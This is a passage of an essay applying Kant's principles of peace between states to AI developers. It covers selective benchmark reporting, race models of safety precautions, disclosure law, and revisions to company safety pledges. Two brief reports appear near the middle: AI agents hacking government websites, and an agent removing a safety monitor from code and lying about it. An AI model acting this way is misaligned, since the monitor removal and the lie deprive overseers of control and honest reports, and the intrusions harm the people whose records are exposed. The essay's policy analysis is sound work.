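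An AI developer would be using a ruse if it tested an unreleased model on a public website under a code name. Competitors cannot tell whose model it is, but they know that companies do this, and nobody has promised not to. A developer would commit treachery if, to gain a few weeks, it falsely told its rivals that a training method they all use had produced a model that evades monitoring, and asked them to suspend the method while everyone investigated. Once its rivals found out, they would hesitate to act on the next warning, which might be genuine.

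A false safety report is more like the invented warning than the code name. Generals are expected to find out for themselves where the enemy is, and cannot complain if he misleads them. But a developer publishes a safety report so that other people can rely on its tests, and an agreement between rivals would probably have to use the same kind of report. The ban on such false claims is therefore strict by the criterion for strict norms toward rivals.

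### Publishing only the best scores

Developers can also mislead with true figures. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rate each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. The press and the industry came to treat its table as the main ranking of AI models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site had an unstated policy of letting a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In one month before Meta released its Llama 4 models, it had 27 versions in private testing. There was also no guarantee that the version in the public table was the one customers could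 use.

An invented example shows how much selection can inflate a rating. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good, but chance in the voting scatters their measured ratings around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor that submits only one version may be rated too high or too low, but its rating will be right on average.

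Companies with many models on the site also collected more of the users' prompts and votes, which they could train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7 percent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. That test resembles the Arena, so the gain may come more from practice on its style of question than from a general improvement in the model.

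Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study because they thought the site was showing one of those models too rarely. They disclose this, and they credit the organisers with building a valuable service whose faults may have accumulated gradually. Their interest in the result is a reason to treat the estimates with care, but the count of 27 versions does not depend on an estimate.

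Each published rating was real, so a rule that banned only false statements would not cover this practice. It still fails the publicity test, because readers would have discounted a rating if they had known it was the best of 27 results. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every result and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Companies could then still test under code names, but they could no longer hide bad scores.

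An inflated chatbot rating mostly harms customers and competitors, and the site that published it can correct it. It would be much worse if a developer ran a safety test on 27 versions and reported the one that passed by luck. If every developer did this, passing the test would mean little, and so would any agreement that relied on it. The strict ban therefore has to cover true statements selected to mislead, at least where a later agreement would depend on them.

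### Why telling rivals everything can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to doubt that developers should tell each other everything, even though misleading rivals is harmful. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

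Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *μ*, measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions, because when capabilities vary widely, a team can seldom make up the difference by being less careful.

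Armstrong and colleagues compare three levels of information: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. In 2013 they thought that AI researchers were close to the first level, since nobody knew how hard the problem was.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both teams know this, and their enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. The follower can beat that score by lowering its safety to just under 0.5, for an expected payoff of just under 0.5. If it let the leader win, its expected payoff would be only half of 0.7, or 0.35. The follower therefore competes, and the leader has to cut its precautions in response.

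This stops once the leader's safety level is down to 0.4. Its score is now also 0.4, and to beat that the follower would have to cut its own safety level below 0.2, for a payoff of less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by competing. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

The leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.05 leads to a 90 percent chance of disaster, while a gap of 0.5 or more means the leader can be completely safe. The danger is therefore greatest when two teams discover they are almost level.

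Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. In the abstract, Armstrong and colleagues make the stronger claim that danger increases the more the teams know, but the last row is an exception, which they discuss later in the paper. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

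Different teams take risks depending on whether they know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak as well. When each team knows both capabilities, two strong teams will also cut corners if their capabilities are close.

The model assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead gives the weaker side a chance. It models a race between two states, where a number *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead matters. If one state's score is 0.2 higher, its chance of winning is about 55 percent when *m* is 1, 77 percent when *m* is 6 and 98 percent when *m* is 20.

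They confirm that knowing nobody's capability is never more dangerous for states than knowing only their own, but they reverse another part of the earlier result. In their main example, where enmity is high, at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and states that learn they are close gain too little from cutting corners to make it worthwhile.

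It isn't clear which case describes AI. Frontier developers often overtake one another, which suggests that a small lead does not yet decide much. But a developer that expects its models to start improving themselves may believe that a lead of a few weeks will decide everything, and it will base its precautions on that belief. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could raise the risk for this reason. They also find that the danger is greater at every level of information if the loser's tests can cause disasters too, and AI developers all run their own tests.

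These are simple models, and their percentages are not forecasts. They do show that a general duty to tell rivals everything about one's capabilities would not be safe in all circumstances, so a strict rule would be a mistake here. The models also assume that teams cannot make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach, which is a serious problem for Kant's purposes.

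A developer therefore has latitude, in roughly Kant's sense, over how much to disclose and to whom. It may delay or limit what it publishes about its capabilities while publication would speed up the race, but it should not use this as an excuse never to tell anyone. It can show an outside evaluator or regulator what it withholds from competitors. Nothing in the race models supports keeping safety methods secret, because the dangerous information in those models is about who is ahead. A team that learns an easier way to make its AI safe also has one less reason to neglect safety.

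### Whether a developer may exaggerate to deter a rival

The strongest case for bluffing comes from the same model, although Armstrong and colleagues do not consider lies. Suppose the leader in the example above is 0.2 ahead but claims to be 0.6 ahead. If the follower believes this, it thinks it would have to cut its safety level below 0.4 to overtake even a completely careful leader. It expects a payoff of 0.5 from letting that leader win, so it gives up. The leader can then take full precautions, which reduces the chance of disaster from 60 percent to zero.

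A lie by the follower can make the race more dangerous. If the follower is 0.6 behind but claims to be only 0.1 behind, and the leader believes it, the leader will cut its safety level from 1 to 0.2. The chance of disaster then rises from zero to 80 percent, even though the follower could not have won the race anyway.

Even the leader's lie helps only if the follower gives up when it thinks it is behind. The Soviet Union tried something similar. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount how Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, declared in October 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States raced to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and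 the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that a boast without proof does not create public information. The Americans knew only that they were probably behind the Soviets, not by how much. In the model, a state that believes it is weak takes more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the build-up might not have happened if the Soviets had backed up their claims. This is speculative, because the Soviets had no such arsenal to show. Real demonstrations can also start a race, as the launch of Sputnik did that same month.

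*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with human players. Participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who lagged were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. These results may not carry over to AI companies, but a company has more to lose by falling behind, so it may well feel the pressure more strongly. If a developer persuades a rival that the rival is losing, it should expect the rival to hurry.

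Exaggeration is usually a bad way to deter anyone, but not every boast is treachery. When a chief executive calls his new model the best in the world, competitors treat it as advertising and test the model themselves. A vague remark that something impressive is coming is no worse than the hint about a launch date. Exaggeration stops being a permitted bluff when the developer presents it as a finding, because others are then meant to rely on it. Examples include an invented test result in a safety report or a false capability figure given to a regulator.

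The same applies to understating what a model can do. Once rivals have agreed on a limit, a developer has more reason to understate a capability than to overstate it, and doing so would directly defeat the agreement. A developer that is ahead and wants its rivals to know can let an outside evaluator confirm its lead.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI went much further than honesty requires on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of perplexity and proposed that all developers use it as a common measure of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text it has not seen. The usual figure is its logarithm, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better prediction.

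The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model among 2.1. Pachocki wants developers to commit to staying within certain limits until they can better understand and monitor what AI is doing.

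Developers normally guard internal pretraining metrics as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki admits that publishing them gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. In terms of the race models, he has moved the industry a little closer to public information, which might lead rivals to speed up if they find that they are close. But he disclosed the figures as part of a proposal to limit the race, which is a good answer to this concern. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a related bargain, in which a leader shares some technical discoveries and a follower agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous technology.

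Kant also gives a positive version of the publicity test, under which maxims that *need* publicity to succeed agree with both right and politics (8:386). A proposal for a common limit fits this version well because it cannot work unless the other developers hear of it.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure, and Pachocki lists several. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to success at particular tasks, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Reasoning step by step before answering also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and OpenAI's models had improved enormously in the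 meantime.

A developer could therefore report a truthful score, stay below an agreed limit and still advance rapidly in other ways. If it knew the score was misleading and published nothing else, it would be deceiving readers through selective reporting. Pachocki avoids this by naming the weaknesses of perplexity and proposing other measurements to use alongside it.

Others in the industry share some of these doubts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief says different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal does not specify the safety milestone or say who would verify it.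 OpenAI also took its figures from its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. For now, the disclosure is most useful as evidence that OpenAI is willing to make a sacrifice, which a rival can see without checking the numbers.

### California's rule against misleading statements

Some of these norms are already law in California. The governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the act has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main disclosure provisions are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

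Subdivision (e) forbids a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks, and may not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The ban does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a careless mistake may be an offence even if it was honest.

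Because the rule includes the word "misleading," it can apply to a developer that reports fifteen refusals and omits five failures. But it covers only catastrophic risk, so a false claim to have the best programming assistant falls under other laws. The penalty is also small. Amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, while Anthropic raised about $80 billion when it listed its shares.

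The act treats disclosure differently from false statements. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, but it may redact them where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

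Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This arrangement fits the race models fairly well, since the state learns about a powerful unreleased model without competitors finding out.

A ban on misleading statements may encourage companies to say less, because a company that never mentions catastrophic risk cannot mislead anyone about it. The required reports only partly solve this problem, since they do not oblige executives to speak frankly in interviews. The good-faith exception should also help, although a cautious lawyer may still advise silence.

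Silence is hardest to defend when people outside the company are in danger. UA.News, relaying Euronews, reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked government websites in the United States and Australia. If an AI agent gets into a government's health insurance portal, officials need to know quickly so that they can close the gap, find out whose records it saw and warn those people. The developer may need a few days to establish what happened, and it need not publish the method for others to copy. But for every further week it delays, officials must make decisions about their own systems without facts that the developer has. A developer's latitude to keep quiet about capabilities does not cover intrusions, because telling the victim does not reveal which developer is ahead.

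Telling rivals about a failure can also help them. In October, according to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed that one of its GPT-6 Astra agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. The admission was embarrassing, but it showed other developers what to look for in their own agents.

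## Safety promises with secret or open exceptions

A developer that reports its test results truthfully can still mislead its rivals about what it will do next. A promise to stop training in certain circumstances depends more on trust than a claim about an existing model does, because outsiders can rerun tests on the model but cannot inspect the developer's intentions.

Kant's first preliminary article concerns promises with secret exceptions. It treats a peace signed with a secret reservation as a mere truce. The other party believes the war is over and sends its soldiers home, which it would not do during a truce.

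Kant thinks this trick is beneath the dignity of a ruler, and of any minister who works out the reasoning for him. He adds drily that people who measure a state's glory by its constant growth in power will find his view pedantic. In the second appendix he describes a subtler version, in which diplomats word a public treaty so that they can later interpret it to their advantage. His example is the distinction between the status quo in fact and the status quo in law. If a treaty restores "the status quo" without specifying which, each side can claim the one it prefers.

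A safety promise can contain a secret reservation even if its full text is public. This happens, for example, when a company promises to pause "if the risks become unacceptable" but it alone decides what is acceptable and has privately decided to accept almost anything.

### The publicity test

The same appendix (8:381–386) contains the publicity test, which condemns plans that can succeed only in secret. Kant derives it by setting aside the particular circumstances of states and their citizens. Only the publicity of public law then remains, since nobody can have a right that he could not claim openly. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez point out that the test differs from the categorical imperative because Kant imagines how an ideal public would react to hearing the plan, rather than what would happen if everybody acted on the principle.

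One of Kant's examples resembles the problem of safety promises. A state has promised another state money, military aid or a province, and then finds that keeping the promise would threaten its own survival. Its ruler claims two roles. As sovereign he answers to nobody, but as the state's highest official he answers to the state, and as an official he releases himself from the promise he made as sovereign. Kant replies that if the ruler announced this principle, other states would avoid alliances with him or unite against him.

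An AI developer might have the following plan: "We will promise to pause, and resume quietly if a rival gains on us." The test then runs like this:

1. State the whole plan, including its purpose. The developer wants its rivals to slow down too, and it wants to be training again before they notice if one of them gets too close.
2. Suppose that it publishes the plan and every rival reads it.
3. Work out what the rivals would do. They could never tell whether the developer was still pausing, because it has said that it will not tell them. They would also know that it will resume as soon as one of them catches up. They would probably keep training.
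4. Compare this with the purpose. The developer needed its rivals to slow down, and the announcement gives them a reason to hurry, so the plan works only in secret.
5. Check that the plan affects other people's rights. A surprise party also depends on secrecy, but it threatens nobody. This plan takes advantage of rivals who gave up time because they believed a promise.

The plan fails, but if the developer also promised to announce when a rival's progress makes it resume, it could publish the whole plan and still expect some rivals to slow down. Suppose two equally advanced developers both pause. If one resumes secretly and the other finds out four months later, the first may have gained a lead as long as any in the industry. If it instead gives a month's notice, both can resume at the same time, so the condition for resuming gives neither an unfair advantage.

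The standard objection to Kant's publicity test is that a party strong enough to fear no opposition can announce an unjust plan and still carry it out. A developer that controlled most of the world's AI chips could declare that it would pause and resume development whenever it liked, and ignore everybody's safety rules. Kant concedes that passing the test does not prove a plan just, because whoever has decidedly superior power has no need to hide his plans (8:384–385).

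The test can also wrongly condemn people who need secrecy because they are weak. Kant uses it to condemn all rebellion, since rebels have to plot in secret, while a ruler can openly threaten to execute their leaders. He does so while admitting that a tyrant suffers no injustice when his people depose him. Few people today would blame the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944 for keeping their plan secret. The test is more reliable between parties of similar strength who can each refuse to cooperate. The leading AI developers fit this description fairly well, but a developer and the public do not.

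An openly conditional promise also passes the positive form of the test, because an offer to pause if others do needs publicity to succeed. But some threats need publicity too. A gangster who sells protection has to let shopkeepers know what happens to those who don't pay, and a developer that threatens to drop its safeguards unless its rivals slow down has to let them know about the threat. Kant reasons that a plan that depends on publicity must remove the public's distrust, whereas the gangster relies on fear. Kant left further discussion for another occasion, and as it stands the positive form does not prove a plan just either.

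### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy set capability thresholds, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons, and tied each to a set of safeguards. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level.

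Anthropic's policy had an open exception. A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without comparable safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk. Readers who read only the opening pages could easily have thought the policy was stricter than it was.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In the new version, 3.0, it argues that if one developer paused while others trained without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business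 Insider it would no longer keep its commitment to pause, citing stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons for the change in the post announcing it. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests do not show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish. Some safeguards may also be impossible for one company to build. A RAND report says its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

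Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels of safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. It openly dropped the pledge instead. This counts in its favour under Article 1, because keeping the pledge's wording while removing its substance would have been the kind of hidden reservation the article forbids.

It replaced the pledge with three commitments that depend on competitors. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

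| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
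| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay if the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely situation because leads are short. The second commitment is also hard to trigger because it requires evidence about *all* the relevant competitors. If there were four, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four did would be about 41 percent.

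The first commitment is close to the plan that failed the publicity test, since Anthropic will resume if a rival gains on it, but Anthropic says so openly. The commitment does not include a promise to announce when Anthropic stops believing it has a lead. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases must discuss a new internal model within 30 days. A rival might still learn that a delay had ended only after training had been under way for some time. Announcing the end of a delay on the day it happens would be an easy improvement.

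The introduction to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the wording about unilateral commitments. Anthropic also made clear in April that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require a pause. It used that freedom when it postponed a training run in November. But rivals cannot rely on a voluntary delay as they could on a promised one.

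### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

When OpenAI revised its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause at the time.

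OpenAI's clause is better than Anthropic's first commitment in one respect, because a rival's release is public, while only Anthropic's leaders know whether they still believe they have a lead. OpenAI also promises to say when it uses the exception. This is close to the kind of law Kant wanted, with the conditions written into the rule from the start.

The weakness of OpenAI's exception is that the company decides for itself whether the conditions hold. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects recommendations about deploying models safely, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI can also interpret words such as "comparable" and "meaningfully" in its own favor, particularly when a competitor has just released a popular product.

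Such exceptions could also trigger one another. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a careless company releases a dangerous model at 2. If "more protective" means more protective than that company, OpenAI could drop to 3, and a third developer with the same clause could then do the same. The careless company's release would have led both developers to weaken their safeguards without breaking their promises. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, so its effectiveness depends heavily on who judges whether it has been met.

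### The dates in the White House accord

The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has the opposite problem, because nobody has stated the conditions attached to its promises. On 3 December, officials met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to discuss how to carry it out. According to CNA (2026), the White House said afterwards that the companies had accepted two deadlines.

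By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce by then how it will introduce controls that, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies are to have minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet by that date to review compliance.

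Dates make promises easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, and a failure to answer would suggest that it has not appointed one. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good or whether the minimum standards require anything substantial. The wording of the promises also varies in strength. A company that only *aims* to hold a meeting by the end of January does not break its promise by holding it in March.

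None of the announced dates concerns the pace of development, and the White House mentioned no condition under which a company could stop complying. So a company that privately intends to keep its auditor only as long as its competitors keep theirs would be making a secret reservation. The condition might be reasonable, but the company should state it before the others rely on its signature.

### Whether an open condition is enough

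There is a good case that an openly conditional promise escapes Kant's objection altogether, because his objection in Article 1 is to secrecy, and a competitor who can read the condition knows what has been promised. An unconditional promise can also be less honest than a conditional one. A chief executive who promises to pause whatever happens, while expecting to give in to investors after three months, has a secret reservation that a promise to pause for three months would have avoided.

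However, a truce is still a truce when its conditions are public. Suppose two states sign a treaty that openly allows either to restart the war whenever it thinks it can win. Neither has deceived the other, but both will keep their armies at the border. Similarly, if every developer knows that a pause ends when any of them gains on the others, each has a reason to prepare for the end of the pause by stockpiling chips and planning its next training run.

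An open condition can also be so broad that the promise commits its maker to nothing. This is the trouble with Kant's ruler who may release himself whenever the survival of his state requires it. If he announced this, he would deceive nobody, but nobody would want him as an ally. Similarly, a company that promises to pause "unless competition makes this inadvisable" has not committed itself to pausing, even though it is honest about the condition.

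Even precise conditions can keep every developer from pausing. If four developers each promise to pause once the other three have done so, all four may be sincere and none will ever pause. They need a common starting date or an outsider to tell them to start together. An outsider could also judge whether a condition has been met, so that no company judges its own case. Anthropic writes in version 3.0 that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. Cheng (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that Amodei's September proposals include outside evaluators within the companies and shared limits on the rate of progress.

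An openly conditional promise is therefore not made in bad faith if rivals can observe the condition and promptly find out when the developer acts on it. It is still only a truce, but rivals could use the time to negotiate a better agreement.

### Withdrawing a promise that others have relied on

Treaties often include a right of withdrawal. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001. Russia called this a mistake, but in May 2002 the two presidents signed a new agreement to reduce nuclear weapons. The withdrawal still damaged relations, and when it took effect in June, Russia declared itself no longer bound by another arms treaty.

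North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with immediate effect, although the treaty requires three months' notice. Inspectors had already found in 1992 that its account of its plutonium contained discrepancies, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Notice of withdrawal comes too late to protect other states if the departing state has used its membership to prepare for leaving.

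Breach of surrender, one of Kant's examples in Article 6, shows why giving notice before withdrawing a promise is not always enough. Suppose a garrison opens its gates and hands over its weapons because the victor has promised to spare the soldiers' lives. If he announces the next morning that he is withdrawing the promise, and then shoots them, the notice is useless to them because they have already disarmed. An announced withdrawal differs from a breach only to the extent that those who relied on the promise can still return to their earlier position.

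By this standard, Anthropic did its rivals little harm by dropping its pledge. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of its own, but they did not stop training in reliance on the pledge, and they can revise their policies. No competitor was holding back to match a pause by Anthropic, which wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others carry on, had not yet arisen.

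Other people may have relied on the pledge more than Anthropic's rivals did. An engineer who joined the company because of it can resign but cannot recover the years spent there. A legislator who thought voluntary policies made a law less urgent might need years to pass one. Both are somewhat worse off than the rivals, though still far better off than disarmed prisoners.

The timing also counts against Anthropic. On 10 February it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and two weeks later it replaced the policy. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is hardest. An insurer that cancels its fire policies, with proper notice, at the start of every dry summer breaks no contract, but it leaves its customers without cover when they most need it.

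This does not show that Anthropic was escaping a pause, since crossing that threshold would have required a security standard it already had in place and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. But a competitor could reasonably conclude that developers keep such pledges only until they are about to become burdensome.

Anthropic also gave no advance notice of version 3.0, which took effect the day it was announced. Its own rule requires only that it publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Six months' notice, which the missile treaty required, would have given employees time to object and lawmakers time to reconsider whether they needed a statute. A company can't always wait that long, but it could promise a notice period that applies only when it weakens a commitment.

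### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. It published all of them, which distinguishes them from a secret reservation, but others may still be unable to rely on a promise that changes this often.

Some revision is necessary because the first version was written when these models mostly answered questions in a chat window, and nobody could have written good rules then for models that work on their own for hours. Several changes also made the policy stricter or clearer. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. In October 2024 Anthropic also published a list of its own failures under the first version, such as finishing a round of tests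 three days late, which suggests that it was not trying to hide its exceptions.

But some of the revisions relaxed a rule just as it became inconvenient. After missing the three-month interval between tests by three days, Anthropic extended it to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of safeguards by the time it built models at the current level. In May 2025, the same month it put one of its security standards into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that standard had to stop. Anthropic gave a reason each time, and each reason has some merit. In the last case, it argued that few employees would be capable of stealing a model and that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of outside users.

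Together, though, these changes resemble the lawmaking Kant complained about, in which legislators add exceptions as awkward cases come up. A competitor who has seen several exceptions will reasonably expect more, even if each one was justified and announced.

How much damage a revision does depends on what it changes. A new definition of a dangerous capability need not worry a rival much, since everyone is still learning how to measure such capabilities. But a change in when the developer will hold back, or in whether it will tell anyone that it has resumed, affects what the rival can safely do. Developers could therefore keep the technical parts of their policies easy to revise but commit to giving long notice before weakening a few central promises. One of these should be a promise to announce publicly that a pause has ended on the day it ends.

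## Spying, theft, recruiting insiders and sabotage

A developer that doubts a rival's promises can investigate what the rival is doing. It could buy satellite photographs of a data centre, talk to former employees, or pay a current employee to copy documents. If it dislikes what it learns, it might try to stop the rival's work. Kant's fifth and sixth articles forbid several such acts between states, though ordinary law already covers most of them between companies.

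### Kant's objection to spies

Kant cites spying in his explanation of Article 6 as an example of a practice that outlasts the war. A state that employs spies exploits other people's dishonesty, which nobody can wipe out completely, and so helps it survive into peacetime (8:347). Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez think he had in mind the *General Principles of Warfare*, which Frederick the Great of Prussia wrote in 1748. Frederick advised commanders to recruit spies by bribery and pay them generously. If nothing else worked, they were to send a well-off citizen into the enemy camp with an agent disguised as his servant, and threaten to burn the citizen's house and beat his wife and children if the agent did not come back. Frederick wrote that he had successfully done this himself.

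Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez argue that Kant's theory leaves room for some spying. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:346), Kant lets a state attack first if a neighbour is preparing for war or has become menacingly strong. But a state can't tell what its neighbour is preparing unless it looks, so a right to self-defence seems to require some right to gather information. They would allow spying only to check whether a neighbour's actions match its words, and only after the neighbour has refused to explain itself.

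This shows that a state needs information, but not that it may use any means to get it. Kant limits even a state under attack to permissible means of defence. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez therefore use the philosopher Cécile Fabre's distinction between deceiving an enemy to protect yourself and deceiving him to obtain his secrets. Late in the Second World War, the Allies used a double agent to make Germany shorten the range of its rockets, which spared part of London. Fabre thinks Kant's ethics can allow this, because the lie withholds only a fact the attacker needs for his attack. But a spy who joins an enemy commander's household also deceives the commander's family, who have attacked nobody. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez accept that Kant would object to that.

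An AI developer might protect itself in the first way by giving useless answers to accounts it knows to be fraudulent. It would have to be sure they were fraudulent, or honest customers would get useless answers too.

### What the SALT agreements show

Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez also argue that spying can support trust. Leaders hesitate to negotiate with a state they suspect of hiding its weapons, and spies can settle some of those doubts. Their main example, taken from the legal scholar Raphael Bitton, is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each superpower needed to know whether the other was keeping to the limits, and both agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring. The 1972 agreements called this monitoring "national technical means", which mostly meant satellites. They also banned deliberate attempts to hide from it.

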